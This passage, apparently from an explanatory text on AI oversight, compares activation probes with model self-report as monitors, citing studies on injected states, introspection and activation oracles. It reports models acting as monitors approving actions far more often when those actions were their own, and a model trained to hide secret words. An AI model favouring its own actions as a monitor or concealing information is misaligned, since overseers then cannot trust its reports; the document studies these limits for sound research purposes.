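The probe learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none, so the test doesn't compare their abilities on equal terms, but it does show what an engineer could expect from each. The model's accuracy also depended on the layer, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0. The probe's success doesn't prove that the model was using the same information, because a probe found the right sentence 37% of the time even in a network with random, untrained weights.

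*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found an even wider gap. An injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour and remained readable where the model formed its answer. With training, the model could name the state without error. Otherwise, it rarely reported the state more often than in matching control trials, and never by more than 2.2 percentage points.

One possible reason is that a model can describe only part of its activity. A later edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises research that found a small working memory that the model can report on, while the rest of its processing happens elsewhere. A probe can read activations both inside and outside this memory.

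*Agentic Large Language Models* reports mixed evidence on whether models have special access to themselves. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. A model may also judge its own work too leniently. The earlier edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that models acting as monitors were up to five times as likely to approve an action when it appeared as their own previous step.

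The evidence for separate monitors is much stronger than the evidence for introspection. Probes have run on real traffic with measured costs and flag rates, while most introspection experiments use artificial changes that would not occur in normal service. But a probe can detect only what it was trained to detect, whereas a model's own report could in principle reveal something nobody expected. *Activation Oracles* describes a compromise, in which a second language model is trained to interpret the first one's activations and answer questions about them in words. This method has extracted secret words that a model had been trained to hide, though the second model's answers need checking like any other model's.

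The deployed probes also look for harmful requests, which are easier to detect than bad reasoning. To catch the Lisbon mistake with a probe, the bank would need many labelled cases in which its model had relied on an unsupported assumption. The simple rule about travel time from Chicago would catch it without interpreting the model.
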